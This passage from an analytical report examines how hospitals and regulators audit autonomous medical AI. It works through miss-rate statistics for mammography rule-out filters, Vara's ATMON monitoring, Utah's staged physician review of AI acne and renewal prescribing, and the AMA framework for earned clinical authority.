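A hospital can also pool its results over a year. One that handles 10,000 scans a month would re-read 2,160 in that time, and finding no misses among them would put the limit at about 0.14%. But a fault that began in November would be hard to see in an annual total. The hospital could instead re-read half the discarded scans in the month after any change and 5% at other times.

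### Second looks and reported misses

The amount of work second looks add depends on the threshold for triggering them. PRAIM's safety net alerted radiologists to 86 in every 10,000 examinations, and they found one cancer for every 11 alerts. GEMINI's additional reading used a less strict threshold, so radiologists looked again at about 1,235 in every 10,000 mammograms and found one cancer for every 122 looks. After accounting for the 5% audit, the example would save a net 3,334 readings with PRAIM's rate of second looks and 2,185 with GEMINI's.

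PRAIM's reading times suggest that the saving in time would be smaller, because rule-out mostly removes quick readings while second looks add slow ones.

A second look can't help a patient whose scan nobody read, and it should only raise suspicion, not lower it. A clinician who suspects disease should not drop the suspicion because the model did not flag the scan, as happened with some cancers in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues. A colleague who has not seen the model's score could settle such cases more safely.

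The hospital relies on later diagnoses to reveal missed findings in scans that no clinician read. A family doctor or surgeon who diagnoses the disease can report the miss only if they know that software cleared the earlier scan, so the scan's report should state that no clinician read the image and give a contact for the filter's owner. The owner can then have radiologists re-read the scan, mixed with others, to find out whether the disease was visible. This takes very little reading time and is the only safeguard in the table likely to reveal that a filter regularly misses a disease it was never designed to find. But clinicians will not report every miss, so the number of reported misses can't be used to estimate the miss rate.

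### Having enough staff to return to full review

Returning to full review adds the most work of any safeguard. A department that has reduced its staffing to match 6,400 readings per 10,000 scans would have to do 56% more readings. If the filter had been clearing the same share of examinations that PRAIM's software tagged normal, the number of readings would more than double, and reading time would nearly double.

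If the department has no spare radiologists, the scans will wait in a queue, or staff will be under pressure to keep a doubtful filter running. The hospital can keep some of the time it saves in reserve, arrange for another site to help, or use the filter only for as much work as its staff could take back. All these options weaken the financial case for rule-out, so they belong in the budget from the start.

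### Vara's monitoring system

Vara's European certificate for reporting mammograms without a radiologist depends heavily on an automatic return to full reading. The certificate places the software in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. The certificate covers organised population screening but not women with symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*).

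Vara says its monitoring system, ATMON, tracks the threshold, the cancer detection rate and the recall rate, as well as each site's equipment and daily results. The company compares the arrangement to an autopilot that alerts the pilots when they need to take back control. Neither the company's announcement nor its longer account of the certificate gives the limits or mentions having radiologists re-read a sample of cleared mammograms.

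In the PRAIM study, the average site screened about 1,900 women a month, and the software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If a new machine lowered the scores and that share rose to 67%, the change would stand out from normal variation within a week. Monitoring should also quickly reveal a faulty detector, missing images or a wrongly set threshold.

A change in the number of missed cancers would be much harder to see. The average PRAIM site found about 12 cancers a month, and only about one every five months was in an examination tagged normal. Suppose a fault made the filter tag five times as many cancers normal, without much changing the share of examinations it cleared. If nobody read the cleared examinations, the site would miss nearly one cancer a month, and the number it found would fall from about 12 to 11. Chance alone often produces months with 8 or 16. A single site would need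 more than ten years of detection-rate data to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

Re-reading 5% of the cleared mammograms would also be slow, because it would include one of these cancers only about every 21 months. Pooling data across sites would help if the fault affected all of them. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If every site used rule-out, the same fall could become detectable at that volume in a month or two. For a fault at one site, or one that affected only an uncommon type of tumour, interval cancers might be the first sign.

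A return to full reading also comes too late for women whose mammograms the software has already cleared. If a fault began on Monday and ATMON reacted on Friday, an average site would have reported about 250 mammograms as normal by then. Vara does not describe a procedure for these mammograms. A screening programme could hold back cleared results for a few days, or have radiologists re-read everything cleared since the last satisfactory check.

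Independent commentators on the certificate have focused on the evidence behind it. Constantin points out that Vara's main study, PRAIM, tested a different way of using the software, since radiologists read every mammogram. MedTech Dive notes that Vara funded the study. According to RT Medical, a Brazilian site, no peer-reviewed study has yet evaluated autonomous triage in live use.

An older study came closer to the certified use. Ridley, in *Radiologists and AI*, describes how Vara and two partner hospitals ran software on nearly 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites. In one version, the software itself reported the examinations that were very likely normal and referred the rest to radiologists. But the study was retrospective, so it could not test a monitoring system or show how radiologists would respond to one. Vara says screening programmes will not adopt autonomous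 triage immediately, but the certificate makes broader prospective research possible.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a different approach, in which clinicians review everything at first and less as evidence accumulates. Since 5 October 2026, an app from the start-up Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments to adults in the state. It scores a patient's acne from photographs, combines the score with the patient's medical history, and chooses from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages of review.

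| Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, weekly, after the app has sent it |
| All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

The last stage is a form of auto-accept with an audit, although the app doesn't filter a radiologist's list. Nolla must do more than reach a certain number of patients to move to the next stage. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the app's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time. The app must also miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who should not get the drug and whom it has to pass to a physician. In the first stage, two physicians review each prescription, according to the firm.

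If physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the limit would be 0.6%. But the pilot allows up to 5% disagreement, so the true error rate could be much higher.

| Cases reviewed | Highest plausible rate if physicians never disagree | Highest plausible rate if they disagree with 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
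| 500 | 0.6% | 7% |

A disagreement may only mean that the physician preferred another cream, so the rule on hard stops matters more for safety, but it can be tested only on patients who have a hard stop, such as pregnancy. If 5 of the first 100 patients have one and the app catches all 5, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. After 25 hard stops without a miss, that limit would be about 11%. A state that wanted stronger evidence could have the company test the app before launch on many invented patients with hard stops. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but did not say how many involved a hard stop.

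The last stage's value depends on how many patients use the app, because the number of cases reviewed matters more than the percentage. With 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would be 100 cases, and finding no errors in them would again exclude error rates above 3%. With 200 prescriptions, the sample would be 20 cases, and finding no errors would exclude only rates above 14%. A minimum number of reviews each month would avoid this problem.

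One advantage of testing light oversight on acne treatment rather than cancer screening is that many errors should become apparent quickly. A woman whose mammogram was wrongly cleared may have no symptoms for two years. Acne patients have weekly check-ins, and those who do not improve go to a clinician, according to KSL. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours.

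Utah puts most of the responsibility for supervision on Nolla's parent company. The state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the state licensing division and the company runs for 12 months from launch. It makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring the service and bars it from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm caused by the app's outputs. All parties must sign any change to the safety plan, which gives some protection against scope creep. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement. The office says on its website that it audits companies while their agreements are active.

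### What physicians found in an earlier pilot

Utah's first prescribing pilot, which began in January 2026, illustrates the value of early review. Doctronic, a company, uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, and physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%.

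Without review, in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the system would therefore have renewed a prescription when a physician would have checked something first. How many of those renewals would have caused harm is unknown. A 91% agreement rate would also be too low for Nolla to advance in its own pilot. The physicians thought that 31% of the cases the system had passed to them did not need to be passed on.

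Even these figures may be too favourable. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, that the sample was small, and that the state has started an independent review. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation before forming their own opinion are also susceptible to automation bias, which would raise the agreement rate. A better test would have some physicians decide on treatment without seeing the recommendation, then compare their decisions with the AI's.

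The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately and said people with medical backgrounds should review every such proposal before it starts. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot running but removed two drugs from the list. HealthDay reports that Nolla met with the board before launching its own pilot, and that a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. Nolla's pilot therefore has a named clinician whom the company did not appoint.

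### Professional guidance

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a non-binding framework for AI agents that carry out clinical functions, including triage. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, describes it as one of several efforts by industry groups to provide guidance in the absence of federal regulation. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it covers the function the AI performs, the evidence and the consequences of failure, what the AI may do and under what oversight, and who is accountable.

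The main principle of the AMA's framework is that an AI system should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it only while it performs well. Utah's staged review follows the same principle but specifies numbers. Kallur's summary of the framework mentions no agreement rate, audit size or minimum number of cases, so a hospital that followed it would still have to do calculations like those above. The AMA also seems less confident that AI systems can earn this authority soon than its framework might suggest. According to HealthDay, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said AI that practises medicine alone should meet the same high standards as humans, and that he did not think it could.

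The FDA's discussion paper separates supervised functions from unsupervised ones, whereas the AMA and Utah allow one system to move from close to looser supervision as evidence builds. A manufacturer could meet the design requirements of the EU's AI Act without a hospital checking how many patients the filter misses.

The AMA assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. This approach suits a filter better than a rule that makes the clinician answerable for every output. When nobody has read a scan, it points to the threshold's owner and the manufacturer. But it is fair to hold the owner responsible only if the hospital provides the audit results, the power to stop the filter, and enough radiologists to read the scans when it stops.
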